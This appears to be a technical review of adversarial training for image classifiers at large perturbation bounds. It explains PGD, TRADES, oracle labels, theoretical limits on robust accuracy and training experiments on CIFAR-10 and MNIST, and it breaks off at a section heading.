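# Adversarial training at large perturbation bounds: why standard defences fail and what has been tried instead

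## Perturbation bounds, adversarial training and the true label

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the colour values can cause confident mistakes. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, generates these examples against the network throughout its training and trains it to classify them correctly. This works moderately well when the changes are too small to see, but much worse when the attacker may make changes that a person would notice, even if that person would still name the same object.

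Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, deer and ships. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels. Of the 60,000, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.

### What the attacker may change

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel. The perturbation bound, ε, is the most the attacker may change any one of these values. Papers write it as a multiple of 1/255 because networks usually work with values rescaled to between 0 and 1. At a bound of 16/255, a colour value of 128 may become anything from 112 to 144, while a value of 5 may rise to 21 but can only fall to 0. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, raising some and lowering others.

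The size of a perturbation measured by its largest single change is its L-inf norm. The set of images open to the attacker, starting from an image $x$, is then

$$S(x) = \{\hat{x} : \|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The largest change to any single value is a crude measure of how alike two pictures look. A bound of 16/255 rules out adding 17 to one value out of 3,072, which nobody would notice, but allows every value to move by 16 in a pattern that suggests antlers.

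The customary bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses this bound, "similar to all previous works". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey, so that no classifier can do better than guess.

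### Training against an attack

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard form, as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct class of $x$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the bound that increases the loss most. Training is the outer minimisation, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

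Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used a bound of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. For a single colour value of 128, which may range from 120 to 136, a run goes like this:

1. The attack starts from a random point within the bound, say 131.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for every colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Only the sign matters.
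3. It moves each value by 2 in the harmful direction. If the sign is positive, 131 becomes 133.
4. It returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest end of it. Two more upward steps would take 133 to 135 and then 137, and the attack resets 137 to 136.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the seven steps are done, for all 3,072 values together. In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the return to the permitted range,

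$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

At a fixed step size, a larger bound requires an attack with more steps. Seven steps of 2/255 move a pixel value by at most 14/255, while a bound of 16/255 permits a range 32/255 wide. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) kept the step size at 2/255 and chose the number of steps so that their total length was two and a half times the bound, which gives 20 steps at 16/255.

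To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, so the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. A one-step attack is a poorer substitute for the true maximum. When the team trained networks against one at large bounds, the networks learned to resist the narrow range of images it produces but remained defenceless against PGD.

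Training on PGD images, each with the class of the original photograph as its label, is PGD-AT. A well-known alternative, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors that a network makes under attack into two parts: images that it gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where a small push changes the answer. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

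$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) \; + \; \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The network's output $f(x)$ is its list of class probabilities. CE is the cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, which TRADES computes on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The attack searches within the bound for the image whose prediction differs most from the clean image's prediction, and training reduces this difference. The KL term does not include the correct class.

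The weight β controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unperturbed images. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a mid-sized network with a perturbation bound of roughly 8/255, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), can be added to either method. It shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked images, computes the training update at the shifted weights, and then removes the shift. This is meant to keep the loss low when the weights change slightly, because networks with this property had a smaller gap in robustness between training and test images in the paper's experiments.

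### Two kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the attack and the perturbation bound, so both need to be stated. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Each of these robust accuracies is an upper limit on the share of images that no perturbation within the bound can cause the network to misclassify, since a better attack might find perturbations that the others missed.

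The perturbation bound matters even more. *SDM* (2026), a paper on a new attack, also tests older ones on a single defended CIFAR-10 network. One of these, a self-tuning version of PGD, succeeded 57% of the time at 8/255, 80% at 12/255 and 93% at 16/255.

### The oracle label

PGD-AT and TRADES share an assumption, that every image in $S(x)$ deserves the same class as $x$. Robust accuracy rests on it too. To say where it fails, one needs a name for the class to which a perturbed image really belongs. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, call it the oracle label and write it $O(x)$: the class that a person is likely to give the image. For a clean photograph it is simply the correct class $y$. They then divide the images within the bound into an oracle-invariant set, where the label survives, and an oracle-sensitive set, where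 it changes:

$$OI(x) = \{\hat{x} \in S(x) : O(\hat{x}) = O(x)\}$$

$$OS(x) = \{\hat{x} \in S(x) : O(\hat{x}) \neq O(x)\}$$

Both sets depend only on the image and the bound, not on the network under attack. A good classifier should keep its answer across $OI(x)$ and change it on $OS(x)$, as a person would.

Some images fit neither description well, because nobody could say what they show. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) includes a "garbage class" for them. Addepalli and colleagues set no requirement for how a classifier should label such images, although a strict reading of their formula would put these images in $OS(x)$.

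Tramèr and colleagues also define $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest change that turns an image $x$ into a recognisable member of another class. While the bound stays below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a network that gives one answer throughout $S(x)$ can be right about every image there that has a true label. Once the bound passes $\varepsilon^*(x)$, at least one image in $S(x)$ belongs to another class. A network that gives that image the same label as $x$ is wrong, but the usual robust accuracy counts its answer as correct. Because $\varepsilon^*(x)$ varies between images, a single bound for the whole dataset may be too small for some and too large for others.

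### Three sizes of bound

For CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Bound | A value of 128 may become | Their judgement of the images | What they want from a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 120 to 136 | The change is imperceptible | The original class throughout the bound |
| 16/255 | 112 to 144 | Some look unchanged, others partly like another class | The oracle label, wherever there is one |
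| 32/255 | 96 to 160 | The change is plain, and the label often flips | Nothing: robustness here has no practical relevance |

These boundaries are judgements, illustrated with five photographs, and other researchers place them elsewhere. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) describes 8/255 on the same dataset as "aggressive, slightly perceptible". Shaeiri and colleagues trained networks at up to 32/255 and described their large perturbations as reasonable. Only experiments in which people label the perturbed images can show where the labels start to change.

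The middle regime is also awkward because the result of an attack depends on the network and the type of attack as well as the bound. In the examples that Addepalli and colleagues show at 16/255, a gradient attack on an ordinarily trained network leaves a noisy picture of the same object. The same attack on an adversarially trained network adds features of another class, so that a frog begins to resemble a deer. Robust networks rely more on features that people also use, and following their gradients alters those features. Square, an attack that uses random search instead of gradients, leaves the object recognisable even on the adversarially trained network. A gradient attack is therefore more likely to produce an image in $OS(x)$ as the defence improves.

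### Why defend against changes that people can see

The usual answer is that a real attacker doesn't need to make invisible changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a product or service where an attacker would have to make a change nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. In most of their examples, the attacker can make obvious changes. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must evade software that recognises the footage, but viewers want to see the match and will tolerate odd cropping or a film of a television screen. Someone who wants to get a forbidden image onto a social network only needs to keep its content recognisable. Spammers compose their image attachments from scratch, so there is no original to resemble. Even in the much-discussed case of subtly altering a stop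 sign to fool a self-driving car, the attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

This is a strong argument against stopping at imperceptible changes, but a much weaker one for a larger L-inf bound. Gilmer and colleagues write that raising ε "does not provide a solution", since pictures at the same numerical distance from an original can look nearly identical to it or obviously different. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, is barely visible but counts as a large perturbation under the usual norms. A defence at 16/255 covers an attacker who adds visible noise of limited strength to a given picture, but gives no assurance against cropping or re-filming.

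Addepalli and colleagues cite a result of Tramèr and colleagues to explain why they keep the L-inf norm. If some distance always placed images with the same oracle label closer together than images with different ones, giving each new image the class of its nearest labelled neighbour would reproduce human judgement perfectly. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem itself, and the L-inf norm at least has an exact definition.

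Shaeiri and colleagues have a reason for using larger perturbations that is unrelated to attackers. Networks often rely on shortcuts, patterns that correlate with a class in the training photographs but are otherwise unrelated to it. Perturbations can hide these patterns during training, and larger perturbations can hide stronger ones.

### Three explanations for the failure

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) is about altering images so that networks cannot learn from them, but for comparison it includes adversarial training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy fell from 86.4% after training at 4/255 to 80.6% at 8/255, then much further, to 60.2%, at 16/255.

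Addepalli and colleagues favour label conflict as the explanation. The attack makes an image of a frog look partly like a deer, and PGD-AT then trains the network to classify it as a frog. The same network is also trained to classify real deer as deer. It can do both only by relying less on the features of deer, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. TRADES imposes the same requirement less directly, by tying the prediction on the altered frog to the prediction on the original.

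Shaeiri and colleagues emphasised the role of optimisation. They asked whether learning at large bounds is impossible or whether training merely fails to find a solution that exists. The loss on the training images hardly fell when they started from random weights, but it did fall when they started from a network already trained adversarially at a smaller bound. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty is in finding a solution. It does not rule out a problem with the labels, because a network can reach a low loss by learning to classify deer-like images as frogs.

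The remaining possibility is that the classes are too close together. If two photographs of different classes are less than 2ε apart, some image lies within ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in L-inf norm, or about 54/255. That is more than 32/255, so no two training photographs from different classes conflict at ε = 16/255. It is less than 64/255, so at least one pair does at ε = 32/255. The measurement covers only photographs in the dataset, and the minimum doesn't show how many pairs are nearly that close, but it is still evidence against overlap as the main cause of trouble at 16/255.

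Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are far enough apart, a classifier exists that gives every image within the bound the same class as its original. This result does not count against label conflict, because at 16/255 that classifier would call the frog with antlers a frog, and a person might not.

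## Theory: how the best possible classifier changes as the bound grows

Adversarial training searches for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. If even that classifier is poor at 16/255, better training methods cannot help much. Nobody can compute this best classifier for CIFAR-10. Shaeiri and colleagues prove that finding the classifier with the lowest error under attack is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows the exact distribution of images and labels. This means no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time. But in some much simpler problems, the best classifier can be worked out on paper for every ε.

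### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each value $x_i$ of the image by a weight $w_i$, adds the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum, $w\cdot x$. It is usually trained with the logistic loss, $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x))$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. This loss is small when the sum is large in magnitude and has the same sign as $y$.

The attacker wants to push $y\,w\cdot x$ as low as possible. Each value can be treated separately: the most harmful change to $x_i$ is a full ε in the wrong direction, which costs the total $\varepsilon|w_i|$. Over the whole image the cost is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The worst-case loss is therefore exactly

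$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big),$$

and there is no need for PGD. Many small changes add up. With 3,000 weights of size 0.01, an attacker at 16/255 can shift the total by about 1.9.

The extra term penalises large weights, and a larger ε makes the penalty heavier. If all the weights are zero, the attacker can do nothing, but the classifier ignores the image and the loss is always log 2, or about 0.69. To see when this becomes the best choice, take a small step away from zero in the direction $w$. The average loss over $N$ training images changes by approximately

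$$\tfrac12\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w\cdot m\big), \qquad m=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i .$$

$w\cdot m$ is at most $\|w\|_1$ times the largest entry of $m$, ignoring signs. So if ε is at least as large as that entry, moving the weights away from zero in any direction doesn't lower the loss at first. Because the loss is convex in the weights, no other weights give a lower loss than zero. For two classes of equal size, $m$ is half the difference between their average images. If the average frog and the average deer differ by at most 30/255 in every colour value, a linear classifier trained at 15/255 or above therefore minimises its loss by setting its weights to zero and ignoring the image.

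Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the change with a single data point, $x=1$, a single weight θ, and the loss $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$. Without an attack, the loss falls steadily as θ becomes more negative. An attacker facing a negative θ lowers $x$ to $1-\varepsilon$, and one facing a positive θ raises it to $1+\varepsilon$. These are the resulting losses:

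| θ | No attack | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 3.24 | 4.41 |

At ε = 0.6 the attacker can only bring $x$ down to 0.4, which is still positive, so a negative θ still helps, although less than before. At ε = 1.2 the attacker can bring $x$ down to −0.2, where a negative θ does harm, and θ = 0 has the lowest loss. The switch happens at ε = 1, when the attacker can first move $x$ to zero. The curve has a kink at θ = 0 because the worst-case $x$ jumps there from one end of its range to the other, and the kink gets sharper as ε grows.

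Their Theorem 1 extends this to linear classifiers with three or more classes. It concerns the distance from zero that minimises the loss along each direction in weight space. As ε grows, the set of directions for which this distance is zero never shrinks, and beyond some ε it contains every direction, so the best linear classifier is constant. The set never shrinks because the loss at zero is $\log K$ for $K$ classes whatever the bound, while the loss everywhere else never falls as ε grows.

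The proof of the second half has a gap, since its threshold depends on the weights and grows without limit as they shrink. A shorter argument gives a threshold that works for all weights. Once ε is at least as large as every colour value in the image, the attacker can turn every pixel black. All the class scores are then zero and the loss is $\log K$, so no choice of weights can guarantee a lower loss. For a bright photograph this requires a very large bound, but the two-class calculation shows that the collapse can happen at a much smaller one.

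None of this carries over directly to deep networks, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. A deep network also doesn't have to separate the classes with a single weighted sum. For example, suppose every example of class A has the value 0, and the examples of class B are split evenly between −1 and 1. Both classes average 0, so a linear classifier does best with a weight of zero even when there is no attacker. A small network that checks whether $|x|$ exceeds 0.5 gets every example right for any ε below 0.5. Liu and colleagues saw some deep networks end training as constant classifiers at large bounds, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

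### Images that two classes share

Some limits apply to every classifier, linear or not. The simplest example, from Shaeiri and colleagues, has only two possible images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equally likely and belong to different classes. Without an attacker, a classifier can label both correctly. If the images are no more than ε apart, the attacker can turn either into the other, so a classifier that labels both correctly has a robust accuracy of zero. The best possible robust accuracy is then 50%, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the same class.

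Robust accuracy is already limited to 50% when the two images are up to 2ε apart, because the attacker can move both to the same point. Clean accuracy can still be 100% as long as the images are more than ε apart. A classifier that gives the first label to everything within ε of $x_1$ and the second label to everything else labels both unperturbed images correctly and withstands every attack on $x_1$.

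Real classes contain many images, with some pairs closer than others. Shaeiri and colleagues model this with two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points of equal spread σ. They measure perturbations in the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, so ε here is not comparable with a bound such as 16/255. (Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives an L2 distance of about 3.5.) Assuming that the best classifier has a continuous boundary, its error under attack is

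$$\Phi\left(\frac{-\|\mu_1-\mu_{-1}\|_2+2\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the centres of the clouds and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. With centres 4 apart and σ = 1, the error is 2.3% at ε = 0, 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. At ε = 2 the attacker can move a typical point as far as the midpoint.

The best boundary, halfway between the centres, is the same for every ε below 2. In this example, a larger bound therefore lowers robust accuracy but leaves clean accuracy at 97.7%. Large drops in clean accuracy, like those of CIFAR-10 networks trained at 16/255, need some other explanation.

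Their third model resembles MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. In the model, each value is either −1 or 1, and a different pattern of values is more likely in each class. An L-inf attacker with ε below 1 has no effect, because the classifier can round every value back to −1 or 1. At ε = 1, the attacker can set every value to 0, and the error jumps to 50%.

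On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image in any dataset the same grey. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy then can't exceed 10%. This bound is about eight times as large as 16/255, so it does not explain the problems seen there. A measured robust accuracy above that maximum at ε = 0.5 means that the attack was too weak, as Shaeiri and colleagues found with one of their own MNIST networks.

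### Are the CIFAR-10 classes far enough apart?

The measurements of Yang and colleagues show when the two-image problem first arises in real data. For each dataset they searched for the closest pair of training images with different labels, after removing a few duplicated or very noisy images from two of the datasets. Half of that distance is the bound at which the pair first shares an image:

| Dataset | Customary bound | Closest pair | Bound at which that pair conflicts |
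|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26/255 | 188/255 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54/255 | 27/255 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 24/255 | 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1/255 | 46/255 | 23/255 |

Every CIFAR-10 test photograph is at least 56/255 from any training photograph of another class, so the test photographs are no closer to other classes than the training photographs are. Images of different classes are much closer together in SVHN. Addepalli and colleagues train on it at bounds of up to 12/255, where the closest pair is about to conflict.

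To prove that separated classes allow a perfectly robust classifier, Yang and colleagues construct one. It measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and chooses the class with the shortest distance. Suppose an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 training photograph of a frog by 16/255. The original is at least 54/255 from every training image of another class, so by the triangle inequality the altered image is at least 54/255 − 16/255 = 38/255 from all of them. It is at most 16/255 from a frog, so the classifier still labels it "frog".

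This guarantee covers only images that the classifier has stored. A new photograph of a frog may be 56/255 or more from every training photograph of another class, but even further from every training photograph of a frog. Yang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that perfect robustness is possible on new images, because their theorem covers every image that each class can produce and they measured only a finite sample. They do argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

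Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, can be used to calculate how many errors the close pairs make unavoidable. For two classes of 100 images each, the calculation matches images from one class with images from the other, using each image at most once and allowing only pairs within 2ε. The attacker can move both images in a pair to the same point, so any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. If the largest possible matching has 10 pairs, any classifier will make at least 10 errors on the 200 images, or 5%.

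Yang and colleagues report that earlier work applying optimal transport to standard datasets found no unavoidable error at the usual bounds. The distances they measured between CIFAR-10 training images imply that the unavoidable error is still zero at 16/255, so overlap between these images cannot explain the drop in accuracy at that bound. At 32/255, the closest pair by itself forces only one error in 50,000.

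But Tramèr and colleagues treat the images that a dataset could contain as a small subset of those a person would label. The smallest change that turns a frog into a recognisable deer, $\varepsilon^*(x)$, may produce an image outside that subset. The distance to the nearest deer photograph is thus an upper limit on $\varepsilon^*(x)$, which may be much lower. In MNIST, for example, the closest pair first conflicts at a bound of 0.37 on the scale from 0 to 1, yet Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by no more than 0.3 and got people to read some of them as different digits.

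### One strong feature and many weak ones

Clean accuracy can also fall when no label changes and no two images in the dataset are close together. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show this with an artificial problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example consists of $d+1$ numbers, or features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

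If $p=0.95$, the strong feature $x_1$ matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a very small mean that has the same sign as the label.

With $d=10{,}000$ weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time because averaging cancels most of the noise. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker with a bound of 0.06, or 2η, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. This reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%, although a change of 0.06 is tiny compared with the noise in each feature.

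Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ against an attacker with a bound of 2η or more. For $p=0.95$ this limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

This is because the attacker can imitate examples in which the strong feature is wrong. In 5% of examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak ones point to the right one. A classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it follows the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. In the other 95% of examples, the strong feature is right, but the attacker can reverse the weak ones. Each altered example then looks exactly like one from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier again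 follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong label. It therefore still classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, or 19% of all examples.

The alternative is to use only $x_1$, which gives 95% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training finds this solution for a standard type of linear classifier, with a clean and robust accuracy of $p$ at every bound below 1. So in this model, clean accuracy drops by about five points at a very small bound and does not drop further as ε rises from 0.06 to 0.99.

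CIFAR-10 networks behave differently, losing far more clean accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255 than between 4/255 and 8/255. Features of many different strengths would produce a more gradual decline, because each increase in ε would make another group unusable. Tsipras and colleagues found something like this in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The robust classifier gave no weight to features only weakly related to the label, and adding more such features to an ordinary classifier raised its accuracy but made it less robust.

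In this model, the distances between examples in a dataset also reveal little about robustness on new examples. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, random noise almost certainly makes any two examples differ by several units in at least one feature, which is far more than twice the bound of 0.06. The sample would therefore pass the test that Yang and colleagues applied to CIFAR-10. A classifier that had memorised the sample could be perfectly robust on it, but no classifier can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on new examples.

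Addepalli and colleagues use the same model to argue that the type of network determines what an attack does to an image. They treat $x_1$ as the feature that decides the oracle label and the weak features as irrelevant to it. They first observe that an attack on an ordinary classifier changes the weak features but not the oracle label. This follows from the model because an ordinary classifier relies on the weak features, and a small bound is enough to reverse them.

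The second observation, that an attack on a robust classifier changes the oracle label, does not hold when η is small. The robust classifier here is the sign of $x_1$, where $x_1$ is either 1 or −1. The perturbation that Addepalli and colleagues give for it changes only $x_1$, by 2η (they write α for η). With η = 0.03, $x_1$ moves from 1 to 0.94, which changes neither the classifier's answer nor the oracle label. To reverse the sign, 2η would have to exceed 1. If η is 3/√d, as in the example above, that requires fewer than 36 weak features, each of them right more than 69% of the time, which is too often to call them weak. The observation also conflicts with the result of Tsipras and colleagues that this classifier keeps its accuracy at every bound below 1.

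The model does support a claim about the direction of an attack. The robust classifier responds only to $x_1$, so an attack that follows its gradient must change the feature that matters to a person. Whether that change is large enough to alter the label depends on ε. The label changes at ε = 1 in the model, but we can't infer from this whether it changes at 16/255 in a photograph.

At bounds above 1, the model is a clear example of label conflict. The attacker can reverse $x_1$, which also reverses the oracle label. The classifier's prediction follows the sign of $x_1$, so it agrees with the oracle on every perturbed example. But its robust accuracy is zero, because the usual measure compares predictions with the original labels. A constant classifier would score 50%, so adversarial training would select it instead.

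### Features that are too robust

Label conflict doesn't always cause poor accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues adapted the model to explain how a network can perform well at a bound so large that the true labels change. Their version has a hidden value $z$ of +1 or −1 and a feature $x_1=z/2$ whose sign defines the oracle label, so changing $x_1$ by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the label. A second feature, $x_2$, equals $z$ or $-z$. It is almost useless in the population as a whole, where it agrees with $z$ perhaps 50.5% of the time. The model also has many weak features.

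People who assemble a dataset tend to leave out odd or untidy examples. In the model, this makes $x_2$ much more reliable inside the dataset than outside it. Inside the dataset, it agrees with the oracle label with probability at least $1-\alpha/2$ for some small $\alpha$, which is 99% when $\alpha = 0.02$. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels in a digit as a real example. This is presumably a poor clue to whether handwriting in general shows an 8, but it is a fairly good one within MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it.

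Their theorem concerns the classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is 1 or −1, a perturbation of 0.99 cannot reverse its sign, and the classifier has a robust accuracy above $1-\alpha/2$ at that bound. (The proof ignores the small share of wrong labels that the data model allows, and counting them lowers the figure slightly.) Within the same bound, an attacker can reverse $x_1$, and with it the true label, without changing the classifier's output, and under this attack the output never matches the oracle's.

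At any bound between 0.5 and 0.99, adversarial training would choose this classifier over one that uses $x_1$, because the latter has zero robust accuracy when scored against the original labels. The usual test results would not reveal this. Clean accuracy is also about 99%, because the test images come from the same tidy dataset.

A robust classifier can fit its training data only if no two images with different labels can be perturbed within the bound into the same image. CIFAR-10's training images meet this condition at 16/255, so a network can still label a frog perturbed to look like a deer as a frog without misclassifying any of them. The drop in clean accuracy at that bound suggests that CIFAR-10 does not have enough overly robust features to make up for those the attack removes.

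Tramèr and colleagues propose using data augmentation to expose the problem. If training randomises $x_2$ and the weak features, only $x_1$ still predicts the label, and no classifier can have high robust accuracy at bounds above 0.5. Training at a larger bound would then fail, as it should, because the labels it enforces are wrong.

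## Training experiments: why the loss stops falling

On MNIST, adversarial training fails abruptly as the bound grows. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained Mądry and colleagues' network with the bound set to every multiple of 0.1 up to 1.0, where pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They used 40 steps of PGD for both training and testing.

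| Bound | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

Every larger bound gave 11.35% again, except 0.7, which gave 10.28%. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens among its 10,000 digits, so the failed networks evidently classified every image as a 1 or, at 0.7, as a 7. An attack can't change a constant output, which is why accuracy was the same with and without the attack.

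At a perturbation bound of 0.5 or more, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than chance, but the attacker can't do this at 0.4. Sharma and Chen found the failure understandable because such large perturbations are plainly visible, but visibility alone doesn't explain why a network would learn nothing.

### Starting from a robust network

Shaeiri and colleagues tracked the worst-case loss on the training images, which shows whether a network can fit even its training examples. Starting from random weights, this loss hardly fell at bounds above about 0.35 on MNIST or 16/255 on CIFAR-10. At 0.4 on MNIST, they tried a different random initialisation scheme, a ResNet-18 in place of their small network, batch sizes from 16 to 10,000 and various PGD settings. They also tried SGD and Adam at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. None of these changes helped.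 Training against a one-step attack did lower the loss, but the network only appeared robust.

In a second experiment, they took a network already trained adversarially at a smaller bound and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training images) at the larger one. The loss fell with this method, which they call extended adversarial training. An MNIST network that moved from 0.3 to 0.4 had 98% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy at 0.4, compared with 15% robust accuracy at 0.4 for a network trained only at 0.3. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work, so being able to recognise digits already is not enough.

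The results on CIFAR-10 were less impressive:

| Training bound | Clean | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | At 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Increasing the training bound to 16/255 raised robust accuracy at that bound from 18% to 32% but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. After the increase to 32/255, the network classified only a third of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy under attack at 32/255 was 16%, not far above the 10% that a constant classifier would get.

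The network trained only at 8/255 is a weak baseline, since it was not trained against perturbations as large as 16/255. A network trained from random weights at 16/255 would be a better one, but Shaeiri and colleagues report only the training loss for such networks. They measured all the robust accuracies using PGD with 200 steps. They also tried a range of other attacks on the MNIST network trained at 0.4, which did not lower its accuracy much, but did not repeat this on CIFAR-10, where they considered the accuracies low enough already.

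They also tried raising the bound gradually from zero, which they call iterative adversarial training. On MNIST, with an increase of 0.01 per epoch, the network reached 91% at a bound of 0.4, slightly better than extended training. On CIFAR-10, they tried linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either overfitted or had poor robust accuracy.

### The line between two sets of weights

To see why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from the initial weights $\theta_0$ to the final weights $\theta_1$:

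$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They computed the worst-case loss at 200 points on this line for a batch of 512 training images. With random initial weights and a small bound, the curve was convex, so moving downhill from any point leads to the lowest loss on the line. As the bound grew towards 0.4, the curve stopped being convex. It was close to convex again when the line started at the weights of a network trained at 0.3.

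In this last case, the loss at the old bound of 0.3 stayed low along the whole line. Extended training therefore seems to search only among weights that are already robust at 0.3, which would explain why five epochs are enough.

These plots are suggestive but not conclusive. Each one shows a single line through a space with a huge number of dimensions. Training does not follow that line, so it might easily go around a bump on it.

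### Small gradients at first, jumping gradients later

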